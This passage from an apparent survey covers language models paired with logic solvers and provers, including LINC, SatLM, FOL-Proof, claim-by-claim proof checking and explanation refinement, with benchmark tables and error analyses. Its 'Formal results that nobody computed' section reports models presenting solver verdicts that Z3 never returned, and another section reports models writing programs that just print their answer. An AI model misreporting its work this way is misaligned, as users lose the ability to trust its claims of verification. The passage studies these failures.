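*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate the whole problem ten times, with some randomness, instead of repairing faulty translations. Prover9 labels each version, and LINC discards the versions with syntax errors and takes the most common label among the rest. For example, if two versions fail to run, five give True and three give Uncertain, the answer is True. Voting removes mistakes that the model makes occasionally, but not those it makes nearly every time.

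*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses Z3 for every problem. If the model writes the constraints x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the question asks for x − 2, Z3 finds x = 2 and y = 1, so the answer is 0. Z3 can also catch some mistranslations that have no syntax errors. For example, the constraints x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 contradict each other, while x = y + 1 and x > 0 leave many possible answers. In both cases SatLM can decline to answer.

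The table compares each system with chain-of-thought prompting of the same model. Scores are percentages.

| System and model | Test | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | PrOntoQA | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | LSAT questions | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| LINC, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | about 72 | 98.3 |
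| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | ProofWriter | 80.1 | 99.7 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 | LSAT questions | 23.5 | 35.0 |

The solver helped most on long proofs. Logic-LM's advantage over chain of thought on ProofWriter grew from 7.1% on questions that need no inference steps to 39.4% on those that need up to five. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 was already nearly perfect without a solver, and translation only added mistakes. These weren't syntax errors, since all of its formulas ran.

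On FOLIO, LINC's deficit of about three points is not statistically significant, and Logic-LM's gain comes partly from its last step. About a fifth of GPT-4's translations failed to run, and Logic-LM used chain of thought to answer those problems, getting about 73% of them right.

### One problem and a small slip

Here is a problem adapted from FOLIO:

- Every international student has either an F1 visa or a J1 visa.
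- Mike is an international student.
- Mike has an F1 visa.
- Hypothesis: Mike has a J1 visa.

"Either … or" means exactly one of the two here. With ⊕ for "one or the other but not both", a correct translation is:

1. ∀x (Student(x) → (F1(x) ⊕ J1(x)))
2. Student(mike)
3. F1(mike)
4. Hypothesis: J1(mike)

The prover finds no proof of J1(mike), so it tries the negation. Formulas 1 and 2 give F1(mike) ⊕ J1(mike). By formula 3, Mike has the F1 visa, so he can't have the J1 visa. This proves ¬J1(mike), so the label is False (contradiction).

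If the model writes the ordinary "or", ∨, in formula 1, then formulas 1 and 2 give F1(mike) ∨ J1(mike), which is true if Mike has an F1 visa, whether or not he also has a J1 visa. The prover can prove neither J1(mike) nor its negation, so it correctly labels these formulas Uncertain, although that label is wrong for the text.

A slip like this can also produce a false proof. Suppose a shop's rule is that anyone who uses either a coupon or a gift card, but not both, gets free delivery, and Ann uses both. The text doesn't say whether she gets free delivery. If the model drops "but not both", the rule becomes

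∀x ((Coupon(x) ∨ GiftCard(x)) → FreeDelivery(x))

and the prover derives FreeDelivery(ann) in two valid steps. The label is True, with a proof that no logician could fault.

The effect of the mistake depends on its position. The inclusive "or" is logically weaker than the exclusive one. In formula 1, it weakens the premises about students, so a proof is lost. In the condition of the delivery rule, a downward position, it makes the rule cover more people, so a proof appears that should not exist.

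A proof therefore guarantees that the conclusion follows from the formulas, but not that it follows from the text. Ye and colleagues claim correctness only relative to the specification that the model wrote. To trust the verdict, a reader still has to compare the formulas with the sentences, although this is easier than checking a long argument because each formula can be checked separately.

The guarantee does prevent errors caused by how believable a conclusion is, because a prover treats predicate names as arbitrary symbols. The content effect, which the SemEval-2026 shared task on syllogisms was designed to measure, can enter such a system only if what the language model has learned about the world distorts its translation into formulas.

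### How translations go wrong

Olausson and colleagues examined GPT-4's mistakes on FOLIO and found three main kinds in the translations:

- The formulas omit something too obvious for the text to state. One premise is that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and another is that Harry read *Walden*. GPT-4 never wrote that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge.
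- One predicate swallows several facts. GPT-4 wrote NaziGermanPolitician(heinrichSchmidt), from which no rule leads to German(heinrichSchmidt).
- The formulas don't run, often because the model uses one symbol in two incompatible ways. This happened in 13% of GPT-4's translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a smaller open model.

Omissions and fused predicates lose information but rarely add any, so LINC tends to miss inferences. It answered "Uncertain" to 57% of the FOLIO problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought. On True and False answers, its precision was 93% but its recall was only 60%, compared with 81% and 75% for chain of thought. LangPro and ccg2lambda also have high precision and low recall, for much the same reason.

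Chain of thought failed in other ways. In one FOLIO problem, the premises are that students with an F1 visa must apply for a work permit if they want to work, and that Mike must do the same. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, which reverses the rule. It also sometimes labeled a statement false instead of uncertain after finding no evidence for it.

LINC and chain of thought fail in different ways, so their errors overlap little. Of 182 problems, only LINC failed on 29, only chain of thought failed on 24, and both failed on 21, of which 16 were ambiguous or faulty. A system that always picked the correct answer when either method gave it would have scored 88%. LINC has no such selector, and Hy-NLI's results show how hard it is to build one.

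Error messages help only with formulas that don't run. On FOLIO, Logic-LM's repair step raised the share of GPT-4's translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but the accuracy of the translations that ran stayed at about 80%. The repair step would miss the visa error, since a formula with the wrong "or" is still grammatical. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a valid formula may be incorrect, and suggest adding a separate check for accuracy.

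Small differences in naming cause trouble too. In *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) give the example of a model that writes Jompuses(x) in one formula and Jompus(x) in another. A prover treats these as unrelated predicates, even though a person would recognize them as the same word.

A language model is more likely to translate related phrases into unrelated predicates when the wording varies, as it does in ordinary prose. For example, "Mike holds an F1 visa" and "students on F1 visas" could easily become predicates with nothing in common. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA mostly repeat their wording exactly, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how well models translate varied text. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models translate stably across linguistically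 diverse texts.

### Testing whether a formula matches its sentence

Comparing a translation with a reference formula is unreliable because many sentences have several correct translations. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often a prover's verdict on the translated sentences matches the problem's known label. This measure is called the entailment-preserving rate.

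Existing translation methods did poorly on this measure. Lee's team then trained a model to rank its translations by how well they preserved the labels, and repeated the process. This raised the rate by only 1.8–2.7% over the baselines, but it raised EPR@16, a looser version that allows 16 candidates, by 17.4–20.6%. The model evidently became much better at producing a usable translation within 16 attempts, but only slightly better at doing so on the first.

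A matching label is also weak evidence that any particular formula is right. If the visa problem said that Mike does *not* have an F1 visa, both inclusive and exclusive "or" would prove that he has a J1 visa, so the wrong translation would still produce a matching label.

*Divide and Translate* (2024) presents CLOVER, which works out the logical dependencies within a sentence, translates the parts, and combines them, much as a categorial grammar does. To compare two candidate translations, CLOVER uses a satisfiability solver to find a situation in which they disagree, and a language model then judges which one fits the sentence (Clark and Katz 2026, *FOL-Proof*). For the visa rule, that situation would be a student with both visas. It is easier to judge whether the sentence allows such a student than to judge which formula is better. CLOVER achieved the best published results of its time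 on seven reasoning benchmarks, but it still relies on a language model for the final judgement.

FOL-Proof takes that judgement away from the model. It brings back a hand-built grammar to check the formulas:

1. It rejects the model's formula if it is malformed, for example because a variable has no quantifier.
2. The English Resource Grammar, a large handwritten grammar, parses the sentence in every way it allows, up to a limit.
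3. A second tool lists the possible orders of the quantifiers. "Every student saw a teacher" has two, since the students may all have seen the same teacher or different ones.
4. Fixed rules turn each reading into a first-order formula.
5. After matching up the predicate names, Z3 looks for a situation in which the model's formula and a reading differ in truth value. If none exists, the two are equivalent and FOL-Proof certifies the formula.

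If FOL-Proof has searched all the readings and none matches, it rejects the formula. If the grammar can't parse the sentence, or the search is incomplete, it abstains.

Clark and Katz tested this on translations by three small language models. A deterministic reasoner answered each question, either from the first formulas that ran or only when FOL-Proof had certified every formula in the problem:

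| Test | First formulas that run: share of all questions right | Accuracy when it answers | Certified formulas only: share of all questions right | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

Certification removed every wrong answer, but on ProofWriter it also removed two thirds of the right ones. One uncertified premise blocks a problem, and the ProofWriter problems in LINC's test had about 19 premises on average. If FOL-Proof certified each premise 95% of the time, independently, all the premises of a 19-premise problem would be certified only about 38% of the time.

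Language models did badly at judging the same formulas. Clark and Katz built 2,000 pairs of a long sentence and a formula, half of them with one deliberate error. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones, while FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly.

The perfect scores come from controlled, benchmark-style sentences, and FOL-Proof uses a separate set of conversion rules for each benchmark's conventions. The grammar would have far more trouble with real prose. Even on ProofWriter, it abstained on 22% of the correct reference formulas. The grammar also allows readings that people rarely intend. FOL-Proof certified some formulas meaning "No A is P" as translations of "Some A is not P". For an inference system this is a mistranslation, though Clark and Katz treat it as an ambiguity in the English.

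FOL-Proof can also guide repairs. When Clark and Katz simply asked a model to try again on 500 rejected formulas, 4.8% of the new versions received a certificate. Adding a short diagnosis of the mistake raised this to 22.8%. Showing the model the grammar's own formulas raised it to 62.6%, though the model then has little to do except choose a reading and copy it.

### When a solver helps

A prover is worth using if the proof search is too hard for the language model but the translation is not. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested both conditions with GPT-4o. The table gives the best score among the formal languages they tried on each task.

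| Task | Chain of thought | With solver |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, all sizes | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| School arithmetic with very large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% |

In a zebra puzzle, each house in a row has a different owner, colour, pet and so on, and the clues allow only one arrangement. Five houses with five features have (5!)⁵, or about 25 billion, arrangements. A solver can search these by trying a value and going back when it finds a conflict, which GPT-4o did poorly in its written reasoning. The clues state nearly everything the solver needs. With a solver, CodeLlama-13B, a much smaller model, got 20.0% of the hard puzzles right, more than GPT-4o did without one.

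The task in EntailmentBank is to decide whether a conclusion follows from everyday facts about science. The proofs are short, but they depend on unstated information, and the clauses are harder to formalise. The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because GPT-4o wrote these Prolog formulas without a worked example. On the zebra puzzles, adding one raised Prolog's score from 28.9% to 58.8%.

*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 66 tasks. Most models did better when they reasoned in plain text than when they wrote Python, Z3 code or constraints for a solver, and the gap was widest on difficult tasks. For GPT-4o, Z3 worked well on problems with strict logical rules, while plain text worked better for humour, style and loosely worded inference.

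Models trained to reason at length can do much of the search themselves, which weakens the case for a solver. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on zebra puzzles and three kinds of scheduling problem. Each model was tested both on solving the problems directly and on writing programs to solve them. Writing a program gave worse results in 15 or 16 of the 24 combinations of model and task (the paper gives both counts). For the four reasoning models, it was worse in 12 of 16.

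The programs also became less accurate as problems gained constraints. In 10 of the 12 combinations that Amonkar's team examined, accuracy on the most constrained fifth of the problems was less than half of that on the least constrained fifth. Formalising should have held up better on large problems, because the length of the translation should grow only in proportion to the number of constraints, whereas the number of possible schedules grows much faster.

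Most of the mistakes in meaning were wrongly copied constraints, such as a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18. A solver cannot detect such a mistake because both times are valid input. The models also often tried to solve the problem when they were supposed to be formalising it, and sometimes wrote a program that simply printed their answer. Such a program runs without errors, but the solver has not checked the answer, so its correctness is not guaranteed.

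A solver can still save computation. The reasoning models usually generated far fewer tokens when formalising problems than when solving them directly, though this does not show that a solver makes the strongest models more accurate.

### Formal results that nobody computed

A model can also skip the solver and report a verdict as if the solver had produced it. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Know Your Limits*, a study of legal contracts. They relabelled sentence pairs from ContractNLI, a set of inference problems about non-disclosure agreements, according to strict logic. Of the 109 labels that changed, 89 became neutral.

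In one neutral pair, the premise limits the use of confidential information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it, and the hypothesis forbids any use beyond the purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer might accept the inference, but strictly it needs the further assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

Wang and colleagues compared three methods, in which the model labelled the pair directly, translated it into formulas and then labelled it itself, or translated it and let Z3 decide the label. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

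| Model | Direct label | Formulas, model decides | Formulas, Z3 decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When the language model decided the label, it sometimes reported entailment or contradiction as a formal result even though Z3 returned neutral on the same formulas. Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if cases where its code was invalid are excluded. The prompt may have encouraged scope laundering, since it asked the models to classify each pair by running the solver.

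All five models were more accurate when they decided than when Z3 did, so their unsupported verdicts were often good guesses. Z3 was less accurate partly because some of the models' code never ran properly. After three attempts at repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still invalid. But a user who wants a proof can't tell from the model's text whether one exists, so the safe procedure is to read the verdict from the solver's output. Some systems go further and have a prover check each step of a model's reasoning.

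### Choosing among solvers

The choice of solver can matter as much as the choice of model. Lam and colleagues tested four models on the same problems with three solvers. On FOLIO, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with Prover9 but 36.0% with Z3, mainly because 84% of its formulas ran in Prover9 and only 40% in Z3. The order was reversed for Gemini 1.0 Pro on the open-world version of ProofWriter, where it scored 91.0% with Z3 and 62.5% with Prover9. Pyke could not be used on FOLIO because it has no built-in exclusive "either … or".

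In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the solver. The model splits the input into separate questions and identifies the type of reasoning each one needs. It then sends each question to Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or the constraint solver MiniZinc, and another prompt translates it into that solver's language. The researchers tested this on a mixture of five data sets: PrOntoQA, ProofWriter, FOLIO, a set of ordering puzzles, and a set about matching patients to clinical trials.

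The table gives results on the mixture. The last column shows the same model's best score from prompting without a solver.

| Model | Right solver chosen | Accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Best without a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 92.1% | – | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 99.3% | 73.4% | – | 67.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 92.9% | 26.2% | 59.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 97.7% | 12.6% | 50.1% | 60.8% |
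| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 8.0% | 41.0% | 48.7% |

Qwen-2.5-7B chose solvers almost as well as GPT-4o but could rarely write formulas that the chosen solver would accept. Invalid formulas caused 60–80% of the small models' errors. Fine-tuning on translations written by GPT-4o helped a great deal, but even then, only the Qwen model specialised for code did better with solvers than without them.

The high routing scores are weak evidence, like those of the router on the Raspberry Pi, because each data set has its own format and subject matter, which are enough to identify the right solver.

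GPT-4o's 92.1% is still a large improvement on 75.1%. The solver system also did better when one input contained several questions of different types, getting up to 54.4% right compared with 27.3% for language models alone. But the gain came from the more regular data sets. On FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to ordinary prose than those in the other logic data sets, GPT-4o scored 69.1% with the solver and 76.0% without it.

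## Checking a language model's reasoning step by step with a prover

A prover can check a single step of an argument even when a translation of the whole problem fails. As with FOL-Proof's certificates, a small error rate per sentence adds up when every sentence has to be right, and the hard problems in ProverQA have about 18 premises each. A step that draws one conclusion from two premises involves only three sentences, so a model that translates each sentence correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all three right about 86% of the time. A mistake in one step also leaves the other steps intact, whereas one badly formed formula in a translation of the whole problem can stop the prover from running at all.

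### A proposed proof, checked claim by claim

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, built a system around this idea. It has three stages:

1. A language model writes a proof in English as a list of claims. For each claim, it names the premises or earlier claims that support it. It also gives its own verdict: True, False or Uncertain.
2. The model translates each claim and its supports, and nothing else, into first-order logic. Prover9 then tries to derive the claim. The system keeps the claims that Prover9 proves and drops the rest.
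3. If the model's verdict was True or False, the system returns it. If the verdict was Uncertain, the system attempts a repair. It tries to prove the hypothesis from the original premises and the kept claims, and then tries to prove the negation. If either search succeeds, the label changes to True or False.

Hu and colleagues used BERT when MonaLog found no answer. This approach does the reverse, using the prover when the neural model fails to give one.

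A ProofWriter problem shows how the stages work. The hypothesis is "Bob is green", and the premises that matter are:

- Bob is cold.
- Bob is red.
- If someone is cold then they are smart.
- Smart people are furry.
- Furry, red people are big.
- Big people are kind.
- If someone is kind and big then they are not green.

The model, Grok 4.3, made one claim, that Bob is smart, and cited the first and third premises. The prover derived Smart(bob) from Cold(bob) and ∀x (Cold(x) → Smart(x)), and so accepted the claim. But the model then stopped, concluded that nothing connected Bob to being green or not green, and answered Uncertain.

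Four more steps show that Bob is furry, therefore big, therefore kind, and therefore not green. In the repair stage, the prover found a proof of ¬Green(bob) but none of Green(bob), so the final label was False, which is correct. The formulas for the original premises were enough for this proof without the model's claim.

### Scores against whole-problem translation

Canoğlu and Qara tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The table gives the five models' average accuracy as a percentage. The methods in the last four rows use the same proposed proofs and differ only in the repair stage.

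| Method | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 87.0 | 65.0 | 99.5 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 81.6 | 73.9 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 96.4 | 64.8 | 100.0 |
| CLOVER | 76.0 | 93.6 | 72.6 | 99.9 |
| One translation of the whole problem | 77.5 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 100.0 |
| Proposed proof, no repair | 82.3 | 87.4 | 65.0 | 99.9 |
| Repair from the premises alone | 86.9 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
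| Repair from the premises and every claim | 85.2 | 93.1 | 77.0 | 100.0 |
| Repair from the premises and proved claims (full system) | 88.4 | 96.8 | 78.8 | 100.0 |

The full system scores 5.3 points higher than Logic-LM, its strongest rival, on FOLIO and 4.9 points higher on ProverQA. On ProofWriter it scores 0.4 points lower than a single translation of the whole problem, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ProofWriter's short, uniform sentences are easy to translate all at once, so step-by-step checking adds little.

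Each test set has only about 200 problems, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the average lead over the five models is 2.3 to 8.5 points on FOLIO and 2.4 to 7.3 on ProverQA. The system beat Logic-LM with every model on both sets, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-5 Nano's lead on FOLIO was individually significant.

Logic-LM also ran without its step for repairing faulty formulas, although Canoğlu and Qara describe this as its strongest setting.

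### Models that stop too early

On the three sets with an Uncertain label, the models proposed 4.4 claims per problem on average, and the prover accepted 93% of them. The models failed mainly by stopping before they reached the hypothesis. When the right answer was True or False, they answered Uncertain on 19.7% of the FOLIO problems, 18.7% of the ProofWriter problems and 47.4% of the ProverQA problems. They gave the opposite label on at most 3.1%. On ProverQA, proofs that wrongly ended in Uncertain had 4.9 claims on average, while proofs that reached the right answer had 8.7. GPT-5.4 without reasoning made the same kind of error on QMFOL.

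Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stopped early on 64 of the 150 ProofWriter problems whose answer is True or False, while GPT-5 Nano stopped early on only 8. As a result, repair raised Gemini's ProofWriter accuracy by 24.0 points and GPT-5 Nano's by 2.2. Four of the five models are small or fast versions, and Grok 4.3 ran with low reasoning effort. A stronger model that rarely stops early would probably gain much less from repair.

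Most of the improvement comes from giving the prover a second attempt, not from checking the steps. Repair from the premises alone raises accuracy by 4.6 points on FOLIO and 12.0 on ProverQA. Adding the proved claims raises it by another 1.5 and 1.8 points, but lowers it slightly on ProofWriter. Checking still matters if the system uses the model's claims, because adding every claim, proved or not, does no better than adding none on any of these three datasets.

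The checks also indicate how confident to be in the model's verdict. On FOLIO, the model's own verdict was right 87.4% of the time when the prover accepted every claim and 78.5% when it accepted only some. On ProofWriter, the figures were 91.3% and 65.5%. A user can see how many claims passed without knowing the right answer, whereas a single translation of the whole problem gives no comparable signal.

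### Repairs that rest on a contradiction

The repair stage changed 378 labels across all the models and test sets. Of these changes, 326 produced the correct label, 19 replaced a correct Uncertain with a wrong answer, and 33 replaced a wrong Uncertain with another wrong answer.

In 41 of the 52 wrong repairs, the formulas contradicted each other, so the prover could prove anything. One ProverQA problem asks whether Michelle is creative. A premise says that everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves, and ProverQA's "either … or" means exactly one of the two. GPT-5 Nano translated it with the ordinary "or":

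∀x ((ThinksOutsideBox(x) ∨ BringsJoyToAdults(x)) → ExpressSelf(x))

Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box, and another says that she cannot express herself. On the intended reading, she also brings joy to adults, which eventually leads to the right answer, False. On the mistaken reading, the premises imply that she both can and cannot express herself. The system tries the hypothesis before its negation, so it proved "Michelle is creative" from the contradiction and returned True.

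Contradictory formulas therefore always produce True, which is sometimes the right label. Another 28 repairs were right only for this reason. If the system left the label unchanged whenever the formulas contradicted each other, 96.4% of its repairs on ProverQA would be right instead of 78.4%. Its accuracy would fall by 1.5 points, to about 77.3%, because it would lose the answers that were right by accident, but it would still be ahead of Logic-LM.

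A few contradictions came from the claims themselves. In one case the model wrote "Cannot conclude Charlie is nice" as a step in its proof. This is a comment on the proof, not a fact about Charlie, and its translation was the negation of a formula that is always true.

### What the checks leave out

Whenever the model answers True or False, the system returns that answer without requiring a proof. In one FOLIO problem, a premise places Beijing in northern China, and the hypothesis places it in southern China. The model answered False, but the prover rejected the step from "northern" to "not southern" because the premises do not establish that the two exclude each other. FOLIO labels the hypothesis Uncertain, but the system still returned False, an answer many readers would agree with.

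Canoğlu and Qara also tried letting the prover overrule these verdicts. It overturned 13 of 2,500, and 7 of those 13 had been right, so leaving the verdicts alone loses almost no accuracy. In the same test, the prover found a proof for 2,412 of the verdicts. Users who need proofs could therefore get them for about 96% of the model's True and False answers, though this would take extra computation and the usual doubts about the translation would still apply.

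The system accepts a claim if it follows from its supports, even if the prover rejected one of them, so an accepted claim may be unproved. In a FOLIO problem about restaurants, the prover rejected the claim that Subway has a rating above 9 if it is popular with local residents, because there is no premise that Subway is a restaurant. It then accepted a later claim that Subway has such a rating, which followed from the rejected claim. On FOLIO, 12.8% of the accepted claims rest on a rejected claim.

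Checking also takes more computation, because the model writes the proof and then translates each claim separately. This takes more than five calls per problem on average, compared with one for chain of thought, and repairs need additional calls.

### Checking the facts as well as the steps

*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the facts from which the proof starts. On the legal pairs in ContractNLI, a model extracts facts from the contract twice, and a solver works out a verdict from each set. If the two verdicts agree, a language model compares the facts behind them with the contract, and the system withholds the answer if that model judges the facts unsupported.

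Li and colleagues tested this last comparison by running the system with and without it on the same extracted facts. With DeepSeek, the comparison led the system to withhold 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had survived the agreement test, along with 51 right ones. With another model, Seed, the system withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones, so the comparison did more harm than good unless a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one. The model that rechecks the facts can misread a clause in the same way as the model that extracted them.

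Withheld answers also lower the overall score. DeepSeek answered only 79.9% of the pairs and was right on 88.7% of those. If withheld answers count as wrong, its accuracy falls to 70.9%, below the 79.9% it reached with chain of thought. Sending the withheld pairs back to the same model for an ordinary answer raised accuracy to 83.3%, but those extra answers are unchecked.

The solver improved accuracy, but the added checks did not improve it further. On 240 legal problems that need two to four steps, the best method without a solver scored 87.9%, a single translation with a solver scored 98.8%, and the version with the added checks scored 97.1%.

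### Rewriting an explanation until it proves the hypothesis

Provers can also check explanations that people have written. For example, if the premise is "A woman is playing the violin" and the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument", the explanation is the missing fact that a violin is an instrument. These explanations often leave out a fact that a strict proof needs.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, present Explanation-Refiner, which works as follows:

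1. A language model translates the explanation into axioms for Isabelle, a proof assistant like Coq. The premise becomes an assumption and the hypothesis becomes the goal.
2. Isabelle reports any syntax errors, and the model corrects them.
3. The model drafts a proof, and Isabelle checks it.
4. If a step fails, the model receives the failed step and the sentences involved, and it rewrites the explanation. The process repeats for up to ten rounds.

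Logic-LM changes only its formulas in response to an error message. Explanation-Refiner changes the English sentences too, so the result is a new explanation.

Quan and colleagues took 100 problems from each of three datasets. On e-SNLI, which adds a one-sentence explanation to each SNLI pair, GPT-4 raised the share of provable explanations from 36% to 84%. The share rose from 12% to 55% on QASC, whose questions usually have two explanatory sentences, and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree, whose science questions have up to 16.

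A system that is allowed to rewrite the explanation could make almost any hypothesis provable by adding a false fact, so human evaluators read the finished explanations. They found false sentences in 1.8% of GPT-4's QASC explanations and none in the other two sets. One false sentence said that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is wrong for snakes. Some of the WorldTree explanations just restated the premise and hypothesis. In QASC and WorldTree, the hypothesis always comes from the correct answer to a question, so the results do not show whether the model would construct a valid explanation for a wrong answer.

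In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) present the successor system, Faithful-Refiner, which adds a test for contradictions. The system replaces the goal with "False" and has Isabelle try to prove it. If Isabelle succeeds, the axioms and assumptions contradict each other, and the model has to revise the axioms before the real proof begins. This test would catch formulas like those in the Michelle problem. Faithful-Refiner also parses each sentence before translating it, checks whether words like "all" are too strong, and gives the model a list of implications to help it plan the proof.

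With DeepSeek-V3, Faithful-Refiner produced provable explanations for 95% of the e-SNLI problems, 90% of QASC and 73% of WorldTree, compared with 69%, 38% and 31% for the older Explanation-Refiner. Faithful-Refiner also needed fewer model calls per successful explanation, for example 9.5 instead of 27.7 on e-SNLI.

### Repairing one branch at a time

Both of these systems work on the explanation as a whole. *Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to arrange the argument as a tree, with the premises at the bottom, intermediate conclusions above them, and the hypothesis at the top. The system, LLM-TP Tree, then splits each sentence into small facts. "Professional actors are in a summer performance" becomes three facts: the people are professional, they are actors, and the performance is during summer. Isabelle checks the tree from the bottom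 up. If a conclusion does not follow from the sentences below it, the model rewrites only the sentences involved and tries that part again.

The table gives the percentage of explanations that Isabelle could verify, averaged over five models. EntailmentBank is the hardest set.

| Test | Explanation-Refiner, final | Faithful-Refiner, final | LLM-TP Tree, first attempt | LLM-TP Tree, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
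| FOLIO | 61.5 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 87.7 |
| ProofWriter | 72.8 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 94.5 |
| PrOntoQA | 75.7 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 97.3 |
| EntailmentBank | 23.6 | 47.5 | 20.1 | 72.5 |

The published gains of 21.6 to 48.9 points are measured against the 2024 system. Against the 2025 system, the gains are 8 to 12 points on the first three sets and 25 points on EntailmentBank. LLM-TP Tree's first attempts on EntailmentBank were no better than Faithful-Refiner's (20.1% against 20.4%), so its advantage there comes entirely from the repairs. GPT-4o's final score on EntailmentBank fell from 70.0% to 53.3% when sentences were not split into small facts.

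LLM-TP Tree also keeps more of the original argument than the older systems, Faithful-Refiner and Explanation-Refiner, which often got a proof to pass by shortening it. On ProofWriter problems that need five steps, GPT-4o's finished proofs averaged 4.7 steps with LLM-TP Tree, 3.9 with Faithful-Refiner and 3.2 with Explanation-Refiner.

A verified explanation can still rest on a bad formula, and one of the paper's own examples shows how. Quan and colleagues translate a sentence in stages, starting with a bare template and then filling in the things, the events and the participants. For "A forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland", the result is:

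∀x ∀y ∀z ∀e₁ ∀e₂ (ForestFire(x) ∧ Deer(y) ∧ Woodland(z) → (Die(e₁) ∧ Agent(e₁, y)) ∨ (Leave(e₂) ∧ Agent(e₂, y) ∧ Patient(e₂, z)))

The events e₁ and e₂ should be bound by ∃, because the sentence means that some such event happens. With ∀, the formula means that if there is a forest fire, a deer and a woodland, then either every event is that deer's death or every event is that deer leaving the woodland. Isabelle accepts the formula because its syntax is correct, and any proof that uses it starts from an absurd axiom.

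The safeguards against such errors are fairly weak. One check measures a formula's faithfulness by turning it back into English with fixed rules and comparing the result with the original sentence. LLM-TP Tree's average similarity score is 0.89 and Faithful-Refiner's is 0.84, but a wrong quantifier may change the score very little. The system checks the small facts with a neural classifier trained on MultiNLI, which judges whether the full sentence entails each one. The facts mostly reuse the sentence's own words, and BERT's errors on HANS suggest that such a classifier may let some wrong facts through.

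The researchers removed problems labeled Unknown from these tests, so the table does not show how often the system would "repair" an argument whose conclusion does not follow. In a separate accuracy test, LLM-TP Tree beat Logic-LM and LINC overall, but chain of thought sometimes did better, particularly on PrOntoQA.

### Inferring what another player is hiding

*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends step checking to a game in which the hypothesis is about another player's hidden role. Five of the six players receive the same secret word, such as "banana", and the sixth, the spy, receives a different one, such as "apple". Nobody, including the spy, knows who the spy is. In each round, every player describes their word in one truthful sentence, then everyone votes to eliminate someone. The spy wins if they survive until only two players remain, or if the votes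 are tied for three rounds in a row.

The comparison covers three kinds of player, all run by language models. The basic player uses the descriptions directly to write its own or to vote. The attributional player first infers each player's role, then acts on that inference. The player with a prover also uses Isabelle to check which descriptions fit its own word, guesses the other word, and revises the guess after each vote.

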